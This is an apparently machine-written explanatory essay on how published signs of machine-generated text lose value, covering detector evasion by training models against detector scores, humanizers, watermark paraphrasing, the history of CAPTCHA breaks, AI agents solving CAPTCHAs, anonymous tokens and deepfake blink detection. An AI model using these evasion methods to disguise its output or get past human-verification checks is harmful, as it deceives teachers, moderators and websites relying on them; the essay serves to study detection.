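# What happens to signs of machine-generated text once they are published

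## How a published sign can become something models are trained to avoid

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write prose that passes for a person's, but they use some words, punctuation marks and sentence shapes far more often than people do. Teachers, editors and moderators use these differences to guess whether a machine wrote a text, and several companies sell software that does the same. Guessing becomes harder once the differences are public, because writers can delete a word they know looks suspicious, and a company can train its model to use that word less often in everything it writes.

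A *tell* is a feature of a text that appears more or less often in machine writing than in human writing. The best-known example is the verb "delve", which observers named as a ChatGPT word in 2024, although people used it long before there were chatbots.

A *detector*, such as the commercial programs GPTZero and Pangram, scores how likely a text is to be machine-generated and flags texts that score above a chosen threshold. The threshold determines both the *false-positive rate*, which is the share of human texts wrongly flagged, and the *detection rate*, which is the share of machine texts correctly flagged. A stricter threshold lowers both, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate. *LLM Detectors Still Fall Short of Real World* (2024) first sets a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of human texts, then counts the machine texts that score above it.

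Many papers report a single figure, the AUROC, which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen machine text above a randomly chosen human one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most machine text when few false positives are allowed. In *LLM Output Detectability and Task Performance Can be Jointly Optimized*, Saito, Koike and colleagues (2026) tested a 2019 OpenAI detector on essays from Llama-3, a model whose weights anyone can download. The AUROC was 0.87, but the detector caught only 10.5% of the essays at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 5% at a rate of 0.1%.

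### What a tell is worth, before and after

Suppose machines write 20% of all texts, and a tell appears in 40% of machine texts and 4% of human texts. Out of 1,000 texts, 200 come from machines, and 80 of those contain the tell. The other 800 come from people, and 32 of those contain it. So 80 of the 112 texts with the tell are machine-written, and finding the tell raises the probability of machine authorship from 20% to about 71%. Equivalently, because the tell is ten times as common in machine texts, it raises the odds of machine authorship from 1:4 to 10:4.

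Now let the models change while everything else stays put.

| Machine texts with the tell | Flagged machine texts per 1,000 | Flagged human texts per 1,000 | Chance of a machine author if the tell is present | Chance if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80 | 32 | 71% | 14% |
| 4% | 8 | 32 | 20% | 20% |
| 2% | 4 | 32 | 11% | 20% |

If the tell appears in 2% of machine texts and 4% of human texts, finding it makes a machine author less likely. The reader learns almost nothing from not finding it, because 98% of machine texts and 96% of human texts lack it.

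The false-positive rate is 4% in every row, so someone who tracks only that number won't see the sign getting worse. But a teacher who keeps using it to accuse people is wrong in 29% of cases at the start and about 89% at the end. If people also start avoiding the word for fear of suspicion, and their rate falls to 1%, the sign regains some value, because a text that contains it then has a one-in-three chance of being machine-written. However, only 12 texts in 1,000 would still contain it.

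### What disclosure gives away

Disclosure means making a detection signal known, and how much it hands over depends on what becomes public.

The simplest case is a publication that names a feature, such as a word that chatbots overuse. Any reader can act on it the same day, without technical skill.

A company can also let people query its detector without revealing how it works or which features it uses. Outsiders still get a score for any text they submit, so they can tell which of two versions the detector scores as more human. Companies that sell detectors more or less have to allow this, since the scores are the product.

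The remaining case is a public method with a secret key. A *watermark* is a statistical pattern that a provider deliberately puts into its model's text and that anyone with the key can test for. In the green-list watermark, for example, the key determines which words the model slightly favours at each step, so an outsider can know exactly how the scheme works without knowing which words to look for. Saito and colleagues compare a provider's own detector to such a key. The comparison seems fair if the provider keeps the detector private, but the detector in their main experiments is not private.

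### Four routes of absorption

*Absorption* occurs when a tell loses its usefulness because generators, or the people using them, have changed to avoid it. It can happen through edited text that ends up in training data, a laboratory's training choices, users' prompts, or training against a detector. Only the first of these can change a model without anyone deciding to remove the sign.

That route is also likely to be the slowest. People who use chatbots delete the known tells before they publish, so the web pages that a laboratory later collects contain fewer of them, and a model trained on those pages produces fewer. The effect may be small. Developers first train a *base model* to continue text, using an enormous body of it, and then tune the model into an assistant that follows instructions. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, gave both versions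 of a small Llama-3 model the opening sentences of human-written passages and ran the continuations through AI detectors. GPTZero's probability of human authorship was 96.7% for the base model and 30.3% for the tuned one; Pangram's figures were 98.8% and 17.1%. A second model family showed a similar gap. The models were small and the scores do not identify particular tells, but the result suggests that most of what these detectors pick up comes from the later tuning, so cleaner web pages would not remove it.

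A laboratory can train a model to avoid a published sign by filtering texts that contain it out of the training data. It can also change the rewards in *preference training*, which tunes a model towards outputs that human raters, or a reward model standing in for them, score higher. Preference training is itself a plausible source of such signs. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, which found that the ratings strongly favour headings, lists and bold text. If a laboratory penalises a sign, the change reaches every user of its next model. Raters who have read about a sign might also mark it down unprompted, so models could be trained to avoid it without the laboratory having decided that they should.

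Users can also deliberately avoid a sign by forbidding it in the prompt, which is easier than training a model to avoid it. This leaves the model unchanged and removes the sign only from that user's texts, and only as far as the model complies. A *humanizer*, a tool or instruction that rewrites machine text to remove such signs, serves people who do not want to write the prompt themselves. Readers who keep looking for the sign then mostly catch people who made no effort to remove it.

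Training against a detector requires no knowledge of tells. In *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) used a detector's score as the preference signal, so the model learned to produce text the detector rated as more human. Less than a day of training a Llama-2 model this way lowered the AUROC of an OpenAI detector from 0.84 to 0.63. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 8.7 to 9.0. When they accepted more damage to the model, the AUROC fell to 0.30, worse than chance. In a run against GPTZero with almost no restraint on the model, however, the output became nonsense.

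The evasion carried over to some other detectors but not all. Training against the OpenAI detector lowered the AUROC of the commercial detector Originality from 0.99 to 0.69. The AUROC of DetectGPT, which checks how a text's probability changes when someone rewords it slightly, stayed at 0.81. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (2025) describes a detector built on measures of style that researchers had developed to tell human authors apart. The paper argues that text optimized to fool other detectors keeps a style that this one can still recognise.

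Saito and colleagues reversed the reward, training Llama-3 to write text that the detector would score as machine-made while also rewarding the quality of its answers. At a 1% false-positive rate, the share of essays the detector caught rose from 10.5% to 84.5%, and the essays' quality scores rose slightly. So a developer with access to a detector can use much the same technique to erase its signal or amplify it.

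### Whether articles about tells are enough

A model might also avoid a tell just because its training data contains articles about that tell, without anyone editing, filtering or rewarding anything. This is a hypothesis, and the nearest evidence is indirect.

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one that answers every question in German, without giving any examples of the behaviour. The models could then behave as described, but only when the training set restated the descriptions in many different wordings (300 per chatbot) rather than simply repeating them. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested a stylistic habit, a chatbot's preference for words beginning with vowels. GPT-4o picked up this habit more strongly from examples if it had earlier been trained on a description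 of it.

The largest experiment concerns how models behave, not how they write. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch and varied what the training text contained about AI systems. When asked to choose between good and bad behavior, the ordinary model chose bad behavior 45% of the time. Adding stories of misbehaving AIs, about 1% of the training text, raised that to 51%, while adding stories of well-behaved AIs cut it to 9%. The harmful effect did not appear on questions that the added stories had not covered, and after the usual tuning, the model trained on stories of misbehaving AIs misbehaved less than the ordinary one.

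In all three experiments the models moved towards the behaviour in the documents. An article complaining that chatbots overuse a word describes a chatbot that overuses it, and usually repeats the word several times. By analogy, training on the article would strengthen the tell, if it had any effect. Text that portrays an assistant avoiding the word might have the opposite effect, as the stories of well-behaved AIs did. None of the three experiments tested whether reading about a habit of style makes a model drop it, so for now a tell's decline should not be attributed to such reading, particularly as a laboratory's training choices could produce the same decline.

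### Goodhart's law and Kerckhoffs's principle

Economists met a similar problem in the 1970s. Central banks had begun to set policy by the quantity of money, and each tended to pick the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, remarked at a conference in Sydney that year that any regularity found in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (available as Goodhart 1984, *Problems of Monetary Management*). People adjust once someone acts on a number that describes them, and a sign of machine-generated text comes under the same pressure once a flagged text has bad consequences for its author. In *Goodhart's law*, he later called the remark "a humorous, throwaway line" that rested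 on limited observation. It describes a tendency, and we can't predict from it how fast a regularity will collapse or which ones might hold.

Cryptographers have a design rule that dates from 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) translates the second as requiring that the system work without being secret, so that it "can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble". Everything except the key may be public. The third requirement adds that the key must be easy to change, so that after a leak only the key has to be replaced. A list of suspicious words fails this test, because the list is the whole secret and nobody can replace it at will. A watermark can pass in principle. The analogy with ciphers is limited, however, because an attacker needs the key to read a secret message but may only need to reword the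 text to spoil a watermark.

### Surviving disclosure

A detection method survives disclosure if it keeps a useful detection rate at a low false-positive rate after the other side knows how it works. How well it survives depends mostly on who the other side is.

Even a famous tell still works against a careless user who pastes in whatever the chatbot returned, at least until the model itself changes, but a determined evader edits, prompts and rewords. When Saito and colleagues ran watermarked texts through a paraphrasing program, the AUROC of the watermark tests fell by as much as 49.2 points out of 100, while the AUROC for text from their own specially trained model fell by 1.2. They suspect that their training affected sentence structure, which rewording disturbs less, but they did not test this.

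A model developer has the most ways to avoid a published sign, because it can change the model itself. In *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025), the detector Mage caught 99% of machine texts at a 5% false-positive rate, but under 20% after the researchers trained the models to shift their writing style. Nicks and colleagues worked with a model whose weights are free to download, so anyone determined to evade detection can do some of what a laboratory does with a day of computing time.

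## 1997 to 2026: CAPTCHAs, the tests that became problems for machines to solve

Websites had to tell people from programs long before chatbots could write essays. The usual tool is a CAPTCHA, a short test such as typing a distorted word. A visitor must pass it before opening an account or buying a ticket. Three engineers at the security company Sanctum applied for a patent on the idea in 1997, and the search engine AltaVista built the first practical version to stop programs from registering web pages in bulk.

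An online poll in November 1999 showed why sites wanted such a test. The technology site Slashdot asked its readers to name the best graduate school in computer science, and students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs that voted thousands of times. Both universities finished with more than 21,000 votes, while no other school reached 1,000.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon introduced the name CAPTCHA in 2000. It stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". "Public" means that anyone, including attackers, may read the code that generates the tests. CAPTCHAs therefore provide a long record of what happens when defenders disclose their method from the start.

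### A public test built on a hard problem

Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003), in *CAPTCHA*, assumed that an attacker knows everything about a test except the random numbers used to generate each puzzle. This applies Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, with fresh random numbers in place of a secret key. They ruled out any design that depends on a secret database or secret code.

Their definition requires that at least a share α of people can pass the test with a probability above β. It also requires that any program that passes more often than some low rate η can be used to solve a hard problem in artificial intelligence. "Hard" means that no current program solves the problem and that researchers in the field agree such a program would be difficult to write. By this definition, a program that defeats a distorted-word test also advances the ability of machines to read distorted words.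 Either the test keeps bots out or AI gains a new ability, which the paper calls a win-win situation.

The designers did not expect any one test to last. They observed that researchers had eventually solved most precisely stated AI problems, such as chess. They thought this was tolerable because a CAPTCHA only has to work while a visitor is answering it, whereas an encrypted message may have to stay secret for decades. When a program learns to solve one kind of puzzle, a site can switch to another, and the program can't undo the protection the old puzzle already gave.

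A defender can also separate people from programs more reliably by setting several puzzles in a row. Suppose people solve a puzzle 90% of the time and the best program solves it 33% of the time. If a site sets ten puzzles and requires at least seven correct answers, people pass about 99% of the time and the program passes about 2% of the time. The number of puzzles needed grows roughly with 1/(β − η)², where β and η are the human and machine success rates, so halving the gap between them means about four times as many puzzles. Few people would complete that many, and repetition doesn't help once programs do as well as people.

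### Unlimited practice

Mori and Malik (2003) made the first serious break in the same year, attacking two of the Carnegie Mellon designs in *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter*. EZ-Gimpy, which Yahoo used to protect its free email accounts, showed one distorted word on a cluttered background. Gimpy showed ten words overlaid in pairs, and the user had to name any three.

They generated 200 EZ-Gimpy images with the public code, tuned their program on nine and tested it on the other 191. A version that looked for letters and assembled them into words got 83% right, while one that looked for whole words got 92%. On Gimpy, where overlaps hide individual letters, whole-word matching solved 33% of the images, though the test used only 24. In *Distortion Estimation Techniques in Solving Visual CAPTCHAs*, Moy and colleagues (2004) raised the EZ-Gimpy figure to 99% and solved 78% of the puzzles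 in Gimpy-r, a variant with four letters.

Mori and Malik were studying how computers recognise objects in cluttered scenes, a field in which most collections of test images were small. The public code gave them "a practically infinite set of test images". It also supplied the answers, because a program must have the solution to each puzzle it makes in order to grade it automatically. A good CAPTCHA generator is therefore a nearly ideal source of training examples for programs meant to defeat it.

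Keeping the generator private would probably have slowed attackers only a little. To attack commercial CAPTCHAs whose code they didn't have, researchers at Microsoft collected 2,500 puzzles of each kind and labelled them by hand. A later group paid online workers to label 11,000 puzzles from each website. Any site that shows puzzles to strangers provides attackers with examples, much as a company that sells a text detector provides them with scores.

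### From recognising characters to separating them

In *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* (2004), the Microsoft researchers Chellapilla and Simard aimed for a test that people would pass more than 80% of the time and programs less than 0.01% of the time. They set the second figure so low because programs can easily try again after failing. EZ-Gimpy missed that target even against blind guessing, because it drew on a list of about 600 words and one guess in 600 would succeed.

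Their attack on six CAPTCHAs used custom code to cut each picture into single characters, then a neural network to identify each one. The program solves the whole puzzle with probability *s* × *r*ⁿ, where *s* is the chance of cutting the picture correctly, *r* is the chance of recognising a character and *n* is the number of characters.

| CAPTCHA | Picture cut correctly | Single character recognised | Whole puzzle solved |
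|---|---|---|---|
| Mailblocks | 88.8% | 95.9% | 66.2% |
| Register.com | 95.4% | 87.1% | 47.8% |
| Yahoo, second version | 58.4% | 95.2% | 45.7% |
| Yahoo, first version (EZ-Gimpy) | 56.2% | 90.3% | 34.4% |
| Ticketmaster | 16.6% | 82.3% | 4.9% |
| Google | 10.2% | 89.3% | 4.9% |

The EZ-Gimpy result is well below Mori and Malik's because the Microsoft attack deliberately ignored the word list. Even the lowest figures are hundreds of times the target. Yahoo had introduced the second version of its CAPTCHA only in August 2004, and a method almost identical to the one used on Ticketmaster's solved nearly half of its puzzles.

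The network recognised individual characters well in every case. The program solved few of Google's puzzles because their letters touched and it usually failed to separate them. If it had always separated them correctly, it would have solved about 48% of the puzzles instead of 5%. Chellapilla and Simard concluded that designers should make letters hard to separate rather than hard to recognise. Microsoft adopted a design for its Hotmail registrations with extra arcs that could pass for pieces of letters. If a program finds 20 candidate characters and only eight are real, it has one chance in 125,970 of picking the right eight at random.

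This helped for a while. Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues soon warned in *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* (2005) that the tests were becoming harder for genuine users while attackers kept improving. In 2008, other researchers solved Microsoft's CAPTCHA by separating its characters.

### How reCAPTCHA turned answers into labelled data

By then, people were typing more than 100 million CAPTCHAs a day. *reCAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, 2008) used that effort to digitise old books and newspapers. Two text-recognition programs read each scanned page. If the programs disagreed about a word, or the word was in no dictionary, reCAPTCHA distorted the word's image further and showed it to a website visitor next to a second word whose reading was already known.

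The visitor didn't know which word was which. A correct answer for the known word counted as evidence that the visitor was human, and the system stored the other answer as a vote on the unknown word. Each person's answer counted as one vote and each program's reading as half a vote, and the system accepted a reading once it had 2.5 votes. If the first three people agreed with one another and with neither program, the system added the word to the pool of known words and could use it to test later visitors.

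In its first year, reCAPTCHA transcribed more than 440 million words. On a sample of 24,080 words from old *New York Times* articles, it was 99.1% accurate, compared with 83.5% for standard recognition software. Each transcription paired a picture of a word with its correct reading, which is the kind of data a machine-learning system needs for training, and the words were ones that existing software had got wrong. reCAPTCHA was therefore producing data that could help train programs to defeat it. Its designers pointed out that any program able to solve reCAPTCHA could also directly improve the software that digitises books.

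reCAPTCHA was also a strong test at first. Existing attacks that solved some other CAPTCHAs more than 90% of the time failed on every reCAPTCHA puzzle. In *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011) tried a single tool on 15 CAPTCHAs from popular websites. They thought the old limit of 0.01% was too ambitious, so they called a CAPTCHA broken if a program solved at least 1% of its puzzles. The tool broke all but reCAPTCHA and Google's own design, and it solved at least 50% of the puzzles on five of the 13 it broke. Some sites had made the attack easier than necessary. eBay and Baidu, for example, always used the same number of characters, so the tool could guess where to separate them without finding the gaps.

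### The end of distorted text

Three years later, *The End is Nigh* (Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues, 2014) presented a program that did not need custom cutting. It considered many ways to divide a picture, tried to read the pieces in each case, and chose the answer by a vote among the readings. It solved 51% of eBay's puzzles, 28% of Wikipedia's and 5% of Yahoo's without any adjustment between websites. The paper reports about 22% for reCAPTCHA in its results but 33% in its abstract.

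Two of the sites changed their designs during the study. Baidu switched to hollow letters, and the program's success rate rose from 39% to 55%. Google gave reCAPTCHA stronger distortions, but the success rate barely changed. A redesign that hasn't been tested against a good attack can evidently make a CAPTCHA easier for programs to solve.

Bursztein and colleagues also tested whether tighter letter spacing could stop their program without stopping people. They moved the letters of simple six-character puzzles closer and closer together and gave the results to both people and the program. By the time the program's success rate approached zero, people were solving fewer than 20% of the puzzles.

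Google had by then built a neural network to read house numbers in Street View photographs for use in maps. In 2013, it correctly transcribed 99.8% of the puzzles in the hardest category of reCAPTCHA text. The win-win prediction of 2003 held in this case, because the ability that defeated the test was also useful for making maps. This result came ten years after the first published breaks of EZ-Gimpy, but individual designs in between often lasted only months.

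### Pictures, then behaviour

Designers looked for harder problems in computer vision, but several of their replacement tests were quickly broken. Asirra had users pick out the cats or dogs in photographs from animal shelters. Researchers broke it within a year by training a program on image textures. MintEye had users straighten a warped picture, and 23 lines of code defeated it. Two teams separately broke NuCaptcha, which used moving text in video.

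Google's reCAPTCHAv2, which asks users to click every square in a photo grid that contains an object such as a traffic light or a bus, became the most familiar picture test. Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, had 1,400 people solve several common types of CAPTCHA and compared their results with published results for bots. People were right 50% to 85% of the time, depending on the type, and bots were right 85% to 100% of the time. Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, got past all the grids Google showed them, compared with about 70% for earlier programs. They also found that the browser's cookies and history strongly affected how Google treated a visitor.

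That finding fits a move away from puzzles that was already well under way. Since 2014 Google has let many visitors through after they tick a box. Since 2018 it has also offered a version with no puzzle, which gives the website a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the visitor is to be human. Such scores are based on how the visitor behaves and on information about the browser and network address.

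Bursztein and colleagues had discussed both kinds of evidence in 2014. They found that people need about 2.6 seconds to start on a distorted word and roughly one more second for each character, but they dismissed timing as a test because a program can wait before answering. They considered reputation more promising. A site could give easy puzzles to visitors with a good record and hard ones to suspicious visitors, though only a provider with a very large user base would know enough to do this.

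Behaviour scores also break the rule that the whole method be public. Google does not publish how it computes them and can change the computation at any time. The secrecy is partial at best, since anyone can install the service on their own website and see what scores different visits receive.

### AI agents in 2025 and 2026

Every attack so far needed a program written or trained for CAPTCHAs. AI agents, which operate a web browser by looking at the screen, clicking and typing, can attempt any puzzle a site shows them, but in May 2025 they were still poor at solving them. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested them on 20 types of puzzle that involved dragging, counting or clicking in order. According to *CaptchaMind* (2026), a later paper on training solvers, the strongest configurations solved only around 40%.

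Within nine months some of those puzzles had become easy for AI models. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) reported in February, in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 could always pick out an animal, and that such models solved 80–90% of "Bingo" puzzles, in which the player swaps two cells to complete a row. These figures are for single puzzle types, so they can't be compared directly with the 40%. The models succeeded because the puzzles break down into small steps, and an agent can check each one as it goes. For Bingo, an agent took a screenshot of the grid, wrote it out as a table, searched through the possible swaps and clicked twice. Most existing CAPTCHAs can be broken down in the same way.

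Liu and colleagues responded with 27 new types of CAPTCHA that are hard to break down in this way. In some, the key information appears only over time, so no single screenshot contains it. Others require precise dragging. People solved nearly all the puzzles, while agents succeeded less than 10% of the time. Letting the agents reason for longer hardly helped. On a puzzle resembling a jigsaw, one agent pressed "Submit" without dragging any pieces.

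The low scores partly reflect how the team chose its puzzles. They tested candidate types on current models and kept the ones the models did badly on, so the collection shows what agents couldn't do in early 2026. For most types, a program can generate almost unlimited new puzzles along with their solutions, the same feature that Mori and Malik found convenient in 2003. Three months after the collection appeared, *CaptchaMind* presented 16,000 generated puzzles in eight categories to train AI systems to solve CAPTCHAs. Its puzzles were different, and it does not report solving the 27 new types. But it shows that the kind of generator used to defend against AI systems can also produce training material for them.

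A different approach is to check how the visitor reached the answer. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on ten types of puzzle in June. When only the answer counted, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, averaging 90%, and four of the eight agents read distorted text perfectly. For eight of the ten types, the researchers then also required the recorded clicks and drags to be consistent with someone working through the puzzle.

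| Agent | Only the answer counts | Clicks and drags must also fit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.8% | 26.3% |

On puzzles where the user drags a slider into place, Claude Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 98% to 10% when the check was added. Evidence about how a puzzle was solved clearly adds information that the answer doesn't contain. It is less clear how long the advantage will last, because nobody had trained these agents to satisfy the check, the code is public, and developers have since released stronger models. The protection is also inadequate by the field's own standards, because even the weakest of the eight agents had an average success rate of 1.3% with the check, above the 1% at which Bursztein and colleagues would call a CAPTCHA broken.

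### Paying people to solve them

An attacker may not need a program, since a CAPTCHA can't exclude people who are paid to solve it. Businesses sell this service, and Bursztein and colleagues defended publishing their 2014 attack partly by arguing that hiring cheap labour cost less than reproducing the attack.

If one automated attempt costs *a* and succeeds with probability *p*, each success costs *a*/*p* on average. This is cheaper than paying a person *h* per solution only if *p* is greater than *a*/*h*. Chellapilla and Simard assumed that an automated attempt costs about a ten-thousandth of what a person would charge, which gave them their limit of 0.01%.

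If people charge a tenth of a cent per puzzle and an AI agent uses a cent's worth of computing on each attempt, even an agent that never fails is ten times as expensive as a person. A spammer would keep hiring people. The limit of 1 in 10,000, which made sense for cheap scripts, is therefore too strict for costly agents, at least until they become cheap. But the extra cost of one puzzle hardly matters to someone who already has an agent booking a holiday.

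Because paid solvers and capable agents can both get past a puzzle, it can at most make each visit a little more expensive. Websites have therefore begun to accept evidence that doesn't depend on what the visitor can do.

### How a token replaces the puzzle

*Device attestation* lets a server check that a phone or computer is genuine. The manufacturer puts a secret key into a protected chip in the device. The server sends the device a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the server checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records. Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old reply.

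If every website did this directly, sites could recognise a device wherever it went. *Anonymous tokens* avoid that by separating the party that checks the device from the site that admits the visitor. Privacy Pass, a protocol that the Internet Engineering Task Force standardised in 2024, works this way, and Apple has built a version of it into its devices since 2022. In outline:

1. The visitor's browser asks for a page, and the site replies with a challenge naming an issuer of tokens that it trusts.
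2. The browser creates a random token and disguises it mathematically.
3. An attester, such as the device's manufacturer, checks that the device is genuine and hasn't asked for too many tokens.
4. The issuer signs the disguised token without seeing what is underneath.
5. The browser removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original token, and hands both to the site.
6. The site verifies the signature with the issuer's public key and lets the visitor in.

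The disguise in the second step is a *blind signature*. In the version based on RSA encryption, the issuer publishes two numbers, *N* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. They are chosen so that raising a number to the power *e* and then to the power *d* gives back the original number (all arithmetic here keeps only the remainder after division by *N*). The browser has a token *m*, picks a random number *r*, and sends the issuer *m* × *r*ᵉ. The issuer raises this to the power *d* and returns *m*ᵈ × *r*. Dividing by *r* leaves *m*ᵈ, which is the issuer's signature on *m*. The site raises it to the power *e* and checks that the result is *m*. Since the issuer saw only a number scrambled by *r*, it can't recognise the token later, even if it compares notes with the site. (Real systems first process *m* in a way that prevents forgeries.)

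The token method satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle. A better AI model doesn't help an attacker, because forging a signature is a cryptographic problem that doesn't involve seeing or reading. The CAPTCHA designs of 2003 had to rely on hard AI problems for their security.

But a token proves less than a CAPTCHA was meant to, because it shows only that a genuine device requested it. An AI agent running on an ordinary laptop also uses a genuine device. The site's main protection is the limit on how many tokens each device receives, which someone with 1,000 phones can multiply by 1,000.

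### From one device to one person

*Proof of personhood* extends the idea by tying the allowance to a human being. In *Personhood Credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) require that an issuer give each person at most one credential, and that neither the issuer nor the services that accept it be able to connect its uses on different services. A website would learn only that a visitor is a person who hasn't already opened an account there.

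The difficult part is enrolment, when the issuer must make sure that nobody signs up twice. It can check a government identity document or a physical feature. World, the best-known commercial project, photographs people's irises with a custom device. Cryptographic proofs then let people show that they are enrolled without revealing which enrolled person they are.

Personhood credentials would reduce the number of accounts a spammer could get from each hired worker. A person who needs 13 seconds per puzzle, about the average that the reCAPTCHA team measured, can solve over 2,000 in an eight-hour day, and each solution could open a new account. With a credential, the same worker could open only one account on each service, so a spammer who wants 2,000 accounts there would have to find 2,000 people willing to lend or sell their credentials. Some people would, and the privacy protections make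 this trade harder to police because a service that can't identify the holder can't easily tell that someone else is using the credential. Requiring a new scan at each use would help, but it would be less convenient and less private.

And the holder can always pass the credential to their own AI agent. Whether that counts as abuse depends on the site's purpose. A shop trying to stop one buyer from taking 500 concert tickets may not care whether a person or an agent makes the purchase, but letting agents in defeats the purpose of a forum meant for human conversation.

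The burdens fall on people who did nothing wrong. Enrolment may require them to hand over biometric data or identity papers, and they can't change an iris after a leak. Those with an old phone, an unusual operating system or no documents may be locked out. Puzzles exclude people too, and von Ahn and colleagues acknowledged that colour-blind users may fail a test that relies on colour. But someone who fails a puzzle can usually try another, which isn't possible for someone refused by every accepted issuer. Issuers would also gain considerable power. One that is careless, corrupt or under government pressure could issue credentials to invented people or cut off real ones. Accepting several issuers reduces dependence on any one of them, but one person might then collect a credential from each.

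### How far the comparison with text goes

Von Ahn and colleagues, who invented the CAPTCHA, also considered a test based on prose. An examiner with a large secret book would show the visitor a paragraph either from the book or by the best available program, and ask whether it made sense. They thought this might work because no program of the time could write a whole paragraph that made sense, but they rejected it because it depended on keeping the book secret. Language models can now write such paragraphs, so the test would fail even if the book stayed secret.

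Programs can practice against text detectors as they can against CAPTCHAs, as the experiments that used detector scores as a reward have shown. A website's main way to recover is to change the test. When programs learn to read warped letters, it can switch to sliders the same day. A detector has to judge whatever text it receives, so its operator can't set a different exercise when the old signals fade, or request nine more essays so that a small difference between people and machines adds up. The detector also has no known correct answer to check against, whereas a CAPTCHA generator creates the answer along with the puzzle.

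Mistakes by text detectors also do more harm than mistakes by CAPTCHAs. About 4% of answers to reCAPTCHA failed in its early years, and about 90% of users who failed and tried again within 30 seconds passed. Failing and retrying took less than a minute. A student whose essay a detector wrongly flags can't clear their name with a quick second try.

A visitor who passes a CAPTCHA gets in immediately, but an essay or a review stays as it was written, so someone can examine it again years later with better tools. That may help a historian or a journal looking into old papers, but it does little for a teacher who has to return grades within days.

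Teachers can, however, do what websites do and set the task themselves, for instance by having students write in the classroom or explain their essays aloud. They can also ask for drafts and a record of edits, which resemble the click and drag records in Song and colleagues' experiment. If the parallel holds, teachers will be able to use these records to catch people who paste in finished text, but only until tools can generate a convincing history. This method doesn't help with a text that comes without such a record.

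Tokens and personhood credentials carry over least well to machine-generated text because they concern whoever is at the keyboard. A credential attached to an essay would show that a real person submitted it, but that person might have copied every word from a chatbot. Signed provenance records, covered in a later section, concern the text itself.

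## 2016 to 2022: the dispute over whether to publish detectors

In the late 2010s, people who built detectors for fake videos or machine-written text disagreed about how much to reveal. A website can replace a CAPTCHA that programs have learned to solve, but detector builders do not have that option. Much of the argument began with video. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a programme to detect manipulated pictures and footage. A sign described in one study it funded seemed to stop working soon after publication, and the case became well known.

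### Faces that rarely blinked

A *deepfake* is a video in which a neural network has replaced or altered someone's face or voice. DeepFake, a program that became public in early 2018, could put one person's face onto another's body. In June that year, *In Ictu Oculi* (Li, Chang and Lyu, 2018) reported that its faces hardly ever blinked. The program learned a face from still photographs, and few photographs show closed eyes. The paper estimated that a photo taken at a random moment has about a 7.5% chance of catching a blink, and people seldom post the ones that do.

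Their program finds the face in each frame, cuts out the eyes and uses a neural network to classify them as open or closed. The network also uses earlier frames, because a blink spans several. It achieved an AUROC of 0.99 at telling open eyes from closed ones. To test whether blinking separated real videos from fakes, Li and colleagues collected 49 interviews and presentations and made a deepfake from each. The program counted 34.1 blinks a minute in the real videos and 3.4 in the fakes. Every fake fell below 10 a minute, which they took as a normal human rate.

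They did not report how many real videos would fall below 10 blinks a minute. They write that healthy adults blink every two to ten seconds, so some blink only six times a minute. In the June draft, they also give a rate of 4.5 blinks a minute for people who are reading (printed as "blinks/second", evidently a slip) and note that politicians on camera are often reading. A threshold of 10 might therefore flag a genuine speech read from a teleprompter.

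Li and colleagues called blinking "a relatively easy cue" and warned that skilled forgers could add it. Forgers did so within weeks, according to BrandKnew's *These New Tricks Can Outsmart Deepfake Videos*, a reprint of a 2018 *WIRED* article. After the draft went online, the team received anonymous emails linking to YouTube deepfakes whose subjects blinked more normally. Lyu explained that a forger only had to include photographs with closed eyes in the training data, or train on video. A year later he wrote in *The Conversation* that "the latest generation of deepfakes has adapted".

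All of this is Lyu's own account. He did not say how many videos there were or give their blink rates, and people who write to a researcher to show that they have beaten his method are hardly a representative sample of forgers. Measuring the change would have required counting blinks in deepfakes from before and after June 2018. The cause is also uncertain, because a forger who trained on video only to get smoother movement would have gained blinking too. *Outsmarting Deepfake Video*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that a crude deepfake of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, that circulated in March 2022 did blink.

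### Colouring words by how predictable they are

In *GLTR* (2019), Gehrmann and colleagues described the first widely used tool for spotting machine-written text, the Giant Language model Test Room. At each point in a text, GLTR uses a language model to rank every possible next word by probability, then colours the word actually used according to its rank. Words in the top 10 are green, the rest of the top 100 yellow, the rest of the top 1,000 red, and all others purple. After "she poured herself a cup of", the word "tea" would probably be green and "gravel" purple.

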